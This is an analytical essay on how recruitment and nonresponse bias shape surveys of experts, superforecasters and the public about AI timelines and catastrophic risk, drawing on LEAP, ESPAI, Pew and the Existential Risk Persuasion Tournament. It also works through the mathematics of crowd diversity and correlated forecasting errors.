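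This evidence counts against reluctance as the main cause in an invited panel. It applies much less to Metaculus, where nobody is invited and newcomers must decide for themselves that their opinions are worth recording. The women on LEAP's list were also established professionals, and the institute offered them up to $2,000 a year, so confidence may still matter a good deal among volunteers.

### How far apart are the forecasts?

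The next table gives median forecasts from three waves of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey. The first row comes from the April–May 2026 wave, the second from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports the May–June 2026 wave, and the third from *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which reports a wave from late 2025.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
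|---|---|---|---|
| When will AI complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success? | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| How likely is an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage? | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| How much capacity will the world's hyperscale data centres have at the end of 2030? | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |

Experts and superforecasters give fairly similar answers to the first two questions, and the public's answers are far from both. The public expects both slower progress and less harm, so it isn't simply more pessimistic about AI or more afraid of it.

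The three groups nearly agree on data centres. LEAP usually gives everyone the same background and historical figures, which Murphy and colleagues warn can make forecasts less independent. Some of the agreement may come from starting at the same number, 36 gigawatts in 2024. Agreement also depends on the time horizon. The groups' medians for the longest software task AI would manage by the end of 2026 were within half an hour of one another, but their dates for eight-hour tasks differ by up to nine years.

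The gaps between groups also change quickly. In the first three waves, superforecasters expected less progress than experts in 86 percent of the cases where the two groups differed. By spring 2026, superforecasters forecast an earlier date than experts for eight-hour tasks and a slightly earlier one for AGI (2047, compared with 2050).

LEAP has twice asked experts, superforecasters and the public to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the mean rating rose over nine months from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, and only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The gap between experts and superforecasters halved and the gap between experts and the public grew, so an analyst could not have used the 2025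 gaps to correct a survey in 2026.

Experts from different fields gave similar answers. Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of fields on every forecast that clearly measures AI progress. They found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, while chance alone would produce about 20. Economists were not clearly more sceptical about AI, nor company employees clearly more enthusiastic, despite their reputations. But with only 68 economists and 76 people from industry, the test could easily miss moderate differences.

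### A question that did not ask for a probability

One result from the first wave seemed to break the pattern. The average member of the public gave 26 percent to "rapid" AI progress by 2030, while the average expert gave 23 percent. The institute originally reported these figures as the chance of a rapid scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at most things.

The survey had instead described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked respondents to forecast what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each description, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) compares this to an election forecast, where predicting that a candidate will get 55 percent of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55 percent chance of winning.

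An example adapted from titotal shows how far the numbers can diverge. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23 percent chance. If it happens, the expert expects 90 percent of panellists to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, 20 percent will choose it anyway. The expected share is then

0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 = 36 percent

The institute scores such answers by squared error, so this expert's best answer is 36, even though the expert's probability of rapid progress is only 23 percent. If the institute scored by absolute error, the best answer would be 20. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so the published averages probably mix answers to different questions.

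The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the white paper and *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel. The corrected text reports the 23 percent as a share of panellists. The institute also defended the design on the grounds that experts in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, and that a vote gives forecasters a definite result to be scored against. Ezra Karger, one of the authors, argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, and titotal accepted that it did not invalidate the rest of the report. But titotal would have asked for the probability directly and added a question about the vote for scoring, which seems the better design.

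Bouchard also objected to the scenarios themselves. Even in the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Respondents could not choose less progress than that, which might push their answers upwards. An author of the white paper replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

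The wording problem is worse for a comparison of groups than for a single average. Members of the public have little basis for guessing how a panel of AI experts will vote, so they may have given their own opinions more often than the experts did. That alone could explain the three-point difference.

### Pew's experts and Pew's public

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked experts and the public about their attitudes as well as their expectations. To find experts, Pew listed everyone who had written a paper for or presented at selected AI conferences, looked up their email addresses and surveyed those living in the United States. The public sample was a standing panel of randomly selected adults. According to Pew's *Methodology*, 5,410 of the 5,961 panellists contacted in August 2024 responded (91 percent). Including everyone who had declined to join the panel or had left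 it lowers the response rate to 3 percent.

In the main report, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 56 percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Both groups had a gender gap:

| Expect a positive effect | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 63% | 36% |
| US public | 22% | 12% |

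Judging from the overall figure for experts, about three-quarters of them were men. If half had been women, and opinions within each gender had stayed the same, the result would have been about 50 percent instead of 56, so the shortage of women makes AI experts look about 6 points more optimistic on this question.

### Traits or recruitment?

A pool can differ from the population because of its members' traits, such as gender and age, or because of how they joined, such as through a conference, an employer or an online community. The two overlap, since recruiting through AI conferences brings in mostly men, but Pew's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of gender. The experts were 39 points more optimistic than the public, and balancing the genders among them would remove only about 6 of those points. Women among the experts were also more optimistic (36 percent) than men among the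 public (22 percent). Pew's experts presumably differ from the public in education and income as well, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

LEAP asked a very similar question in spring 2026, and its experts gave almost the same answer as Pew's, with 57.5 percent expecting a positive effect. But 42 percent of LEAP's public group expected one, compared with 17 percent of Pew's. Both organisations aimed to represent US adults, and LEAP weighted its group on six traits. The main difference between the two groups is how they were recruited. Pew drew people at random, while LEAP mostly invited people who had already finished long online forecasting projects. Such people may well be more at ease with technology.

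The surveys were conducted twenty months apart and offered different answer options, which could account for part of the gap. Measuring the effect of the recruitment route properly would require two samples with the same demographic makeup, recruited differently and asked the same question in the same week.

Other evidence suggests that some recruitment routes matter less than critics fear. Effective altruists are the group people most often suspect of skewing AI forecasts, and organisers who rely on personal contacts can end up with many of them. In the institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, about 42 percent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. But when Murphy and colleagues reduced the weight of LEAP's effective altruists to match their share of the original list, the overall forecasts barely changed.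 Computer scientists and economists, whom the institute found through quite different lists, also gave similar forecasts.

Forecasts differ most between people who follow AI or forecasting closely and people who don't. How people were recruited explains more of these differences than gender does, but recruitment combines several factors that nobody has yet separated. Someone who presents at an AI conference knows more about the technology than most people, probably earns a living from it and spends time with others who do. Greater knowledge would be a reason to trust that person's forecasts over the public's, while a financial interest in AI would be a reason for caution.

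## Do AI researchers who ignore surveys think differently from those who answer?

The organisers of ESPAI collected the names of invitees from published papers, so after the 2023 round they could look up people who had ignored the invitation and compare their backgrounds and careers with those of people who took part. This comparison can't show what the nonrespondents think about AI, the question that divides the survey's critics and defenders.

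AI Impacts has run the survey four times, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

### Who answered in 2023

Grace and colleagues gathered the names of about 21,800 authors from papers published in 2022 and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Emails to 1,607 of these people bounced. The 2,778 people who answered were 15 percent of the remaining 18,459, or just under 13 percent of the original list.

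The team piloted the $50 reward by offering it to 5 percent of the addresses and nothing to another 5 percent. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The invitation was vague about the topic, but it named some of the organisers and linked to earlier rounds, so a curious researcher could have worked it out.

To find out who was missing, the team took random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. It used public information to make its best guess at each person's gender, region, type of employer, citation count and PhD start year. The last column of the table gives approximate response rates calculated from the published comparisons.

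| Group | How the group compared | Approximate response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | 10% |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | 10% |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average | 10% |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average | 13% |
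| Everyone contacted | | 15% |

These gaps matter only if the groups also hold different opinions, and mostly they did not. Researchers in industry and academia both gave a median probability of 5 percent to an extremely bad long-run outcome from high-level machine intelligence. Among authors with at least 1,000 citations, 59 percent put that probability at 5 percent or more, compared with 57.8 percent of all participants.

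Women generally expected less extreme outcomes than men, both good and bad. But only about one in ten of the researchers were women, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise their share of the sample from roughly 7 to 10 percent. Even if women were 20 percentage points less likely than men to give an extremely bad outcome a 5 percent chance, the overall share giving it that chance would fall by only 0.6 points.

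The samples are also too small to measure some of these gaps well. If a tenth of the sampled nonrespondents were women, the comparison includes about 59 women who ignored the survey and 24 who answered it. The true ratio could therefore be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.0, so women may have been as willing to respond as men. Grace and colleagues also found no significant link between citations and HLMI forecasts, but they had fewer than 65 people in each quarter of the citation range, so they could have missed a difference of several years.

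The results on seniority are less reassuring when it is measured by years in the field. Only 48 percent of participants who had worked in their field for 20 years or more gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. The team could look up nonrespondents' citations but not their years in the field, so nobody knows whether these veterans were especially likely to ignore the email.

### Correcting the HLMI date for region

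Where people studied is the one background trait with a clear link to timing. Participants who did their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. They came to 624 of the 1,609 people in the regional comparison, or 38.8 percent. If they responded at 84 percent of the average rate, their share of everyone contacted was

38.8 / 0.84 = 46.2 percent

The survey was therefore short of them by 7.4 percentage points. Restoring the balance would move the average date by about 0.074 × 11 = 0.8 years, and the move would be towards an earlier date. (This treats the forecast as an average of dates. The actual method averages probabilities, which would give a slightly different answer.)

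The calculation combines two measures of region that may not match. In the paper, the 84 percent refers to people in Asia, while the 11-year gap depends on where people took their first degree. Someone who studied in Beijing and now works in California would count as Asian for the 11-year gap but perhaps not for the 84 percent. The AI Impacts *FAQ* applies the 84 percent to people who studied in Asia, which would remove the mismatch, but the two descriptions can't both be exact.

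The mismatch can't matter very much, however. The corrected date would be about 6 years earlier if every nonrespondent had studied in Asia, and about 4 years later if none had. Both limits assume that nonrespondents from a region think like respondents from the same region.

The survey's sampling frame seems to matter even less. In 2022 the organisers contacted only authors at NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 they added four more venues. HLMI forecasts from authors at the original two venues and those at the added four differed by about three months.

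### How much selection would change the risk figure?

Critics of ESPAI have paid more attention to its risk estimates than to its dates. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* begins with the January 2024 headlines that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Those headlines simplified the question from Grace and colleagues, who had asked participants to assume that HLMI will exist and to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes. The worst outcome was "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example. The median answer for that outcome was 5 percent, and 57.8 percent of participants gave it at least 5 percent.

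Of everyone contacted, 15 percent responded, and 57.8 percent of those respondents gave at least 5 percent. They make up 0.15 × 57.8 = 8.7 percent of everyone contacted. The true share of the contacted group with this view is therefore between 9 percent, if no nonrespondent shared it, and 94 percent (8.7 + 85), if every nonrespondent did.

We can infer almost nothing about the typical researcher from such wide bounds. But some people who work in AI are worried, whatever those who didn't answer think, because more than 1,500 researchers who had recently published at leading venues gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance.

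A more realistic calculation asks how much more willing to respond the worried researchers would have to be. Let s be the share of respondents who gave at least 5 percent, and let k be the response rate of such people divided by the response rate of everyone else. The share among all those contacted is then

true share = (s / k) / (s / k + 1 − s)

With s at 0.578, the results are as follows.

| How likely worried researchers were to respond, relative to others | True share giving at least 5% |
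|---|---|
| Half as likely | 73% |
| Equally likely | 58% |
| 1.37 times as likely | 50% |
| Twice as likely | 41% |
| Three times as likely | 31% |

If worried researchers were 1.37 times as likely to answer as the rest, with response rates of 17.3 and 12.7 percent, the median would be right at 5 percent. At any higher ratio, it would fall below 5 percent. Differences of that size are common. ESPAI's gaps in response rates by gender and employer are larger, and people with ties to effective altruism were about 2.4 times as likely as others to join the LEAP panel.

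### Were worried researchers more likely to respond?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Other critics suspect the survey attracts people who fear AI. Both could be right, since someone who expects rapid progress may also expect it to end badly.

In the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, AI Impacts' post about the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, critics suggested that academics or junior employees might be more likely to respond, and doubted that so broad a group could all be experts. One commenter replied that the 15 percent response rate did not seriously undermine the main conclusions, and that anyone who thought the survey was no evidence should not cite it. The critics were largely right about who responds, since researchers in industry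 and highly cited authors answered less often. But those groups' views were close to everyone else's, so their lower response rate biases the results little.

In the *FAQ*, Katja Grace argues that a 15 percent response rate is normal for a survey of this kind. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26 percent, with an expected rate of about 10 percent for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. This comparison counters the criticism that the survey was badly run, but it isn't evidence about whether the researchers who responded think differently from those who didn't.

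Grace's other arguments are about the selection ratio. She says few recipients could have known that the survey would ask about extinction, because the invitation didn't mention risk. In 2022 she sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk. Every combination got an initial response rate of 8 or 9 percent. Grace says this was not a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the email.

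In 2023, 492 people opened the survey, saw some questions and left without answering any. Grace thinks any bias from this group is small, because only the third page mentioned extinction and many had probably left by then. Her reasoning is plausible, but if all 492 had been unworried, including them would have reduced the 57.8 percent to 49 percent.

Grace thinks researchers who specialise in AI safety are probably more likely to respond. To see how much they could affect the results, she used a question about how much thought participants had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3 percent chose "a great deal", the option for people with a particular interest in the subject. Even if all of them had put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more, 53 percent of the remaining participants would still have put it that high.

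She also looked at participants at the other end of the scale, who had thought little or very little about the subject. It had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 percent, the same as for the whole group. These people are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey out of passionate concern about AI risk, so enthusiasts don't explain the 5 percent median.

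This is the best evidence in the survey's defence, though some of the paper's figures on it are inconsistent. In one table, 71 percent of participants who had thought a lot about these impacts gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance. In another, the median for those who had thought more about the issue is 5 percent. If both tables cover the same group, one of them must be wrong. On the separate questions about extinction, the published medians are 9 percent for people who had thought a lot and 5 percent for people who had thought little, which fits Grace's description of the difference as modest.

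Checking the participants who had thought little about AI risk also misses researchers who have thought about it, consider it nonsense and delete the survey email. Grace knows of a few people who refused because of their opinions. In 2024 she added a link that let people say why they were declining. Only 12 people out of tens of thousands used it, and 2 of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down.

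Two out of twelve is close to the share that would push the result below half. If one nonrespondent in six stayed away out of hostility to the topic and would have given less than 5 percent, and the rest think like the participants, the share giving at least 5 percent would be 49.6 percent. If it were one in ten, Grace's rough estimate from the poll, the share would be 53 percent. Grace doubts that as many as one in ten stayed away for this reason, and a poll of 12 volunteers can't settle the question.

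The most useful next step may be to offer some people much more than $50, an option Grace herself mentions. If the larger payment brought in many researchers who otherwise wouldn't have responded, and their answers matched the rest, that would be direct evidence about the people the survey normally misses.

### What do other surveys of AI researchers show?

In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a survey with much the same sampling frame as the early ESPAI rounds. They wrote to 2,652 NeurIPS and ICML authors, and 524 (about 20 percent) took part. According to Grace and colleagues, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome in this survey was 2 percent, compared with 5 percent in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 ESPAI rounds.

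The gap between these medians may reflect only a small disagreement, because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers, and the median jumps from one popular answer to another. If the share giving at least 5 percent slips from just over half to just under half, the median can drop from 5 to 2 or 3. A modest difference in who responded, or a small change in opinion, could therefore produce the whole gap. The 5 percent median is more fragile than its stability across three ESPAI rounds suggests.

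O'Donovan and colleagues published a survey in 2025 with 53 percent more respondents than the 2023 ESPAI, or about 4,250 people, but only 4 percent of those invited responded. The *FAQ* criticises it for apparently excluding a fifth of completed surveys and reporting no attempt to reduce or measure nonresponse bias. Grace is comparing a rival survey with her own, but the point about measurement is sound. The worst-case bounds on any result are 96 percentage points apart at a 4 percent response rate, compared with 85 for ESPAI, so they are nearly useless for both surveys. ESPAI has the advantage that its organisers looked up some of the people who did not respond.

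An older survey gives some idea of how an interested group can affect the overall result when it makes up much of the pool. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when there would be a 50 percent chance of HLMI (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2016). The median answer was 2040 among people recruited through AGI conferences, 2048 among people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 among both the group of 100 leading AI authors and members of a Greek AI association. The median for all participants together was 2040, the same as the AGI group's.

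The ten-year gap between enthusiasts and prominent researchers does not appear in the mean dates, which were 2073 for the AGI group and 2072 for the leading authors. Both groups included people with very late forecasts, which made the means later.

Selection also complicates comparisons over time. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35 percent of participants said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39 percent preferred faster progress. By November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). Opinion may well have moved that far in three years of rapid progress, and the two surveys also asked different questions. But if supporters of a slowdown were 1.9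 times as likely as others to respond, a true share of 35 percent would also show up as about half.

### Region and wording compared

None of the known differences between respondents and nonrespondents affects ESPAI's dates nearly as much as the choice of question does.

| Comparison | Difference in the date of a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Authors at the original and added venues | about 3 months |
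| HLMI forecast before and after correcting for Asia's lower response | under 1 year |
| Participants educated in Asia and elsewhere | 11 years |
| HLMI in the 2022 and 2023 rounds | 13 years |
| HLMI when participants name years or probabilities | 17 years |
| All tasks and all occupations | 69 years |

The well-known date of 2047 gives equal weight to participants who named years and those who named probabilities, because Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate. Using only the answers in years would move the date to 2040, and using only the probabilities would move it to 2057. Either change is many times larger than the effect of correcting for region.

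The gap between tasks and occupations also appeared in earlier surveys, at 77 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022, so it isn't peculiar to the 2023 respondents. In a preprint, Grace and colleagues suggested some reasons besides the differences in the instructions. Participants may picture physical work when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks. They may also take the occupations question to be about when employers will actually replace people, although the instructions are to consider only whether machines could do the work.

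The team also estimated the date a third way, by asking participants how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. It then assumed that progress would continue at the same rate. The median result was 19 years, close to the answer from people who named years. Answers from the same pool of researchers, in the same month, thus produced estimates of 17, 19, 34 and 93 years for roughly similar achievements.

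Risk estimates can be just as sensitive to wording. In an experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, Karger and colleagues gave college graduates examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to estimate existential risk from AI in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

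Grace doubts that AI researchers would react so strongly. A researcher who meant one in a million would more naturally enter 0 or 1 percent than 5, and participants who had thought most about AI's impacts gave somewhat higher numbers, even though they had presumably come across other unlikely dangers. Both points are fair but indirect. The organisers already assign different versions of a question at random, so they could give half the participants in a future round the lightning example and see whether the median changes.

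## Have forecasting crowds been wrong about AI because they were narrow?

Correcting ESPAI for where its respondents studied changes its forecast date for HLMI by less than a year. That date could still be wrong by decades, because even a representative crowd can share a mistake. Whether a broader crowd would forecast better depends on how its members' errors combine.

### Averaging and spread

Suppose n people forecast a quantity whose true value turns out to be t. Call their forecasts x₁ to xₙ and the mean forecast x̄. Each person's error has two parts:

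xᵢ − t = (xᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − t)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the crowd produces three terms. The term that multiplies the two parts together vanishes, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

(x̄ − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − average of (xᵢ − x̄)²

The squared error of a crowd's mean forecast equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their forecasts. The social scientist Scott Page called this the diversity prediction theorem.

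Suppose two people forecast that a model will score 40 and 60 percent on a test, and it scores 55. Their squared errors average 125, and the variance of their forecasts is 100. The squared error of their mean forecast, 50, is the difference between the two, or 25. If the model scores 90 instead, the variance is still 100, but their squared errors average 1,700, so the mean's squared error is 1,600. Averaging removes most of the squared error when the forecasts fall on both sides of the truth, but very little when they all fall well to one side.

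A more varied crowd can be less accurate. *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* points out that the identity puts almost no restriction on how spread and individual error move together. If a third person joins the first example and forecasts 0, the spread rises from 100 to 622, but the squared error of the mean also rises, from 25 to 469. *Prediction Diversity and Selective Attention in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Nobre and Fontanari, 2020) reports no significant correlation between the spread of the guesses and the crowd's error in three estimation experiments. The paper presents this as a disagreement with the theorem, but the theorem is an identity, so it holds for any set of guesses. The experiments are evidence only against the popular reading of the theorem, that more varied crowds are always more accurate.

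### Correlated errors

Forecasters who read the same papers and start from the same trend lines tend to err together. Suppose everyone's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two people have correlation r. The variance of the crowd's mean is then

σ² × [r + (1 − r) / n]

Recruiting more people shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged. The mean of m independent forecasters would have variance σ²/m, so the crowd is worth

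m = n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

independent people.

| Size of crowd | Worth if r = 0.1 | Worth if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 people | 2.7 people |
| 100 | 9.2 people | 3.3 people |
| 1,000 | 9.9 people | 3.3 people |
| No limit | 10 people | 3.3 people |

As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so with a correlation of 0.3 no crowd can be worth more than about 3.3 independent people. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied a more general version of this problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called the upper limits "remarkably low". The formula also assumes that errors average out to zero over many questions. If forecasters share a bias, it adds to the error the formula accounts for, and averaging their forecasts doesn't reduce it.

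New recruits therefore help by making different errors. Suppose the correlation between two people's errors is 0.3 if they are from the same group and 0.1 if they are from different groups. In a very large crowd drawn equally from two such groups, the average correlation is 0.2, and the crowd is equivalent to 5 independent people, compared with 3.3 for a crowd drawn from one group. If the correlation across groups is also 0.3, mixing the groups doesn't help, however much the members differ in age, gender or nationality.

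### Does demographic variety change the errors?

De Oliveira and Nisbett (2018), in *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds*, set out three conditions that a small, socially diverse crowd must meet to beat a homogeneous one. People's social group must predict their judgements, the effect must be at least moderate in size, and the groups' average answers must fall on opposite sides of the truth. For example, if men's guesses average 80 and women's average 90, a mixed crowd does best when the truth is 85, but a crowd of women does best when the truth is 120.

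The two psychologists asked people to predict quantities such as the points scored in a football game, the votes for presidential candidates and the ratings of two dozen books. They then averaged the answers of groups of eight people from similar or different backgrounds. According to the University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* (2018), the diverse crowds were sometimes more accurate, but usually by a small margin. The three conditions rarely all held at once, mostly because people within a social group disagree with each other so much.

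Forecasters' backgrounds might matter more for AI than for football scores or book ratings. There is also some evidence that diversity helps. *Genetically-diverse crowds are wiser* reports two studies of twins, with 602 participants, in which pairs of unrelated people made more accurate numerical judgements than pairs of twins. But twins usually share a childhood as well as genes, so they are far more alike than two men who both work in AI.

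Differences in how people think have a clearer effect. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* describes three experiments that mixed intuitive and analytical judgements. In the two that measured error correlations, an intuitive judge's errors correlated less with an analytical judge's than with another intuitive judge's, and the mixed crowds did better. In the third, mixed crowds beat purely analytical ones even though the intuitive judgements were individually worse. The gain from mixing grew with crowd size before levelling off. The formula above produces a similar pattern. If errors have a correlation of 0.3 between judges of the same type and 0.1 between judges of different types, mixing reduces the variance by 15 percent for a crowd of two and by a third for a very large one.

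A mixture of disciplines may help in the same way. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023), 86 teams of social scientists forecast trends such as political polarisation and life satisfaction during the pandemic. On average they did no better than 802 members of the public or simple statistical models, but interdisciplinary teams were more accurate than the others. The teams chose their own members, so whatever led some teams to recruit from other disciplines may also have made them better forecasters.

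### The Hong-Page theorem

Lu Hong and Scott Page made a stronger claim for diversity in a 2004 paper, which offered a mathematical proof that a diverse group can outperform a group of the most able problem solvers. In *Making the Difference*, Page extends the argument to companies and prediction.

The paper starts with a simulation in which problem solvers look for the highest of 2,000 points arranged in a circle, each with a random height. A problem solver is a list of three different step sizes between 1 and 20, such as 12, 4 and 13. It looks ahead by each step in turn, moves if the point there is higher, and stops when none of the three leads to a higher point. Hong and Page found that a team of ten chosen at random from the 6,840 possible problem solvers did better than a team of the ten that were best on their own.

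The mathematician Abigail Thompson reproduced this result but rejected the conclusion. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), Thompson argues that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. It assumes that no problem solver always succeeds alone, that all of them together always succeed, and that copies of one problem solver are no better than a single copy. It then compares two groups drawn from an unlimited supply of copies. With six types, fifty random draws will almost certainly include all six, so the random group always succeeds. The best fifty of 10,000 draws will almost certainly be fifty copies of the best type, which sometimes fails. The theorem doesn't apply to hiring or to recruiting forecasters, because no pool of candidates contains thousands of identical people.

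Thompson also tested whether diversity explained the random group's success in the simulation. Groups with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity did worse than the median random group, so Thompson credits the success to randomness. This test is weaker than it looks because the measure compares two lists position by position, and so treats 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different even though they contain the same steps. Ten problem solvers can therefore get the top score with only ten step sizes between them. In the example Thompson printed, the ten best problem solvers also had ten step sizes between them and the random ten had nineteen, which may be why the random group got stuck less often.

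So the simulation may well reflect a real advantage of variety in searching for solutions. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that random groups tend to be more varied than groups of experts when a problem has many false peaks and many search methods. Experiments on people have had mixed results. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* describes work by Krause and colleagues in which diversity beat ability at guessing the number of marbles in a jar but not at an abstract statistical problem.

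None of this carries over easily to forecasts about AI. The problem solvers in the simulation can see at once which of two points is higher, so the group keeps every improvement any member finds. Forecasters can't tell which of two forecasts is better until the outcome is known, and averaging the forecasts gives weight to both.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best test of two differently selected crowds on the same AI questions began with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. Of these, 80 were experts and 89 were superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

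The two groups disagreed sharply about the long run. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives these medians for the period up to 2100:

| Outcome by 2100, from any cause | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

AI divided the two sides more than any other risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, did not materially change either side's views.

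Selection may explain some of the gap. A reader of the announcement noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Spending months on seemingly unpaid work about the end of the world is close to a normal hobby for a superforecaster, but the reader suggested that an expert who agrees to it is probably unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. Nobody appears to have tested this, though the reader proposed doing so by giving participants a personality questionnaire.

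By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. The next table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams, and QuALITY is a reading comprehension test.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
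|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Result on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Result on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the people chosen for their accuracy underestimated it more than the experts did. On the Olympiad question, their Brier score would be about 0.95 and the experts' about 0.84, where lower is better. Answering 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

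Over all 38 questions, though, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in all these cases, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology.

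The tournament also had a comparison group of educated members of the public, whose accuracy was equivalent to about the 3rd percentile of the main participants. Including people like them would have broadened the crowd by adding less accurate forecasters. The average forecast could still have improved if the public had erred in the opposite direction from the main participants, but that seems unlikely on AI, since the public in the later LEAP surveys mostly expected slower progress than the experts did.

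The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so forecasters' errors were far from perfectly correlated. But the median was no more accurate than an algorithm that extended the current trend. Forecasters' short-run accuracy was not significantly correlated with their beliefs about long-run risk, so it can't show whether 6 percent or 1 percent is the better estimate of the probability of extinction.

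### Other forecasts of AI benchmarks

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores from Hypermind, a forecasting platform. The forecasters expected about 13 percent on MATH by June 2022, but the actual score was 50 percent. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt compared newer forecasts from several groups and ranked Metaculus first, about level with Steinhardt's own predictions. The XPT's AI experts ranked next, followed by the XPT's superforecasters and then Hypermind.

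The comparison with the XPT was indirect because the tournament had asked about 2024, which was still in the future. Steinhardt used Metaculus's latest forecasts in place of the actual results. This favours anyone who agrees with Metaculus, but when the institute later scored the forecasts, the experts also did better than the superforecasters on both benchmarks.

Metaculus did best despite its reputation for attracting like-minded people. Steinhardt attributes the errors mostly to a lack of information. In the first stage of the XPT, the superforecasters thought it very unlikely that the MATH score would pass 55 percent by 2024. They had not anticipated Minerva, a Google model that raised the record from 7 to 50 percent in mid-2022. The AI experts' forecast was higher, possibly because they heard about Minerva in time. The superforecasters raised their forecast later in the tournament, though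 the same kind of people were taking part. One participant blamed Hypermind's errors on its software, which had limited how wide a range of outcomes people could enter.

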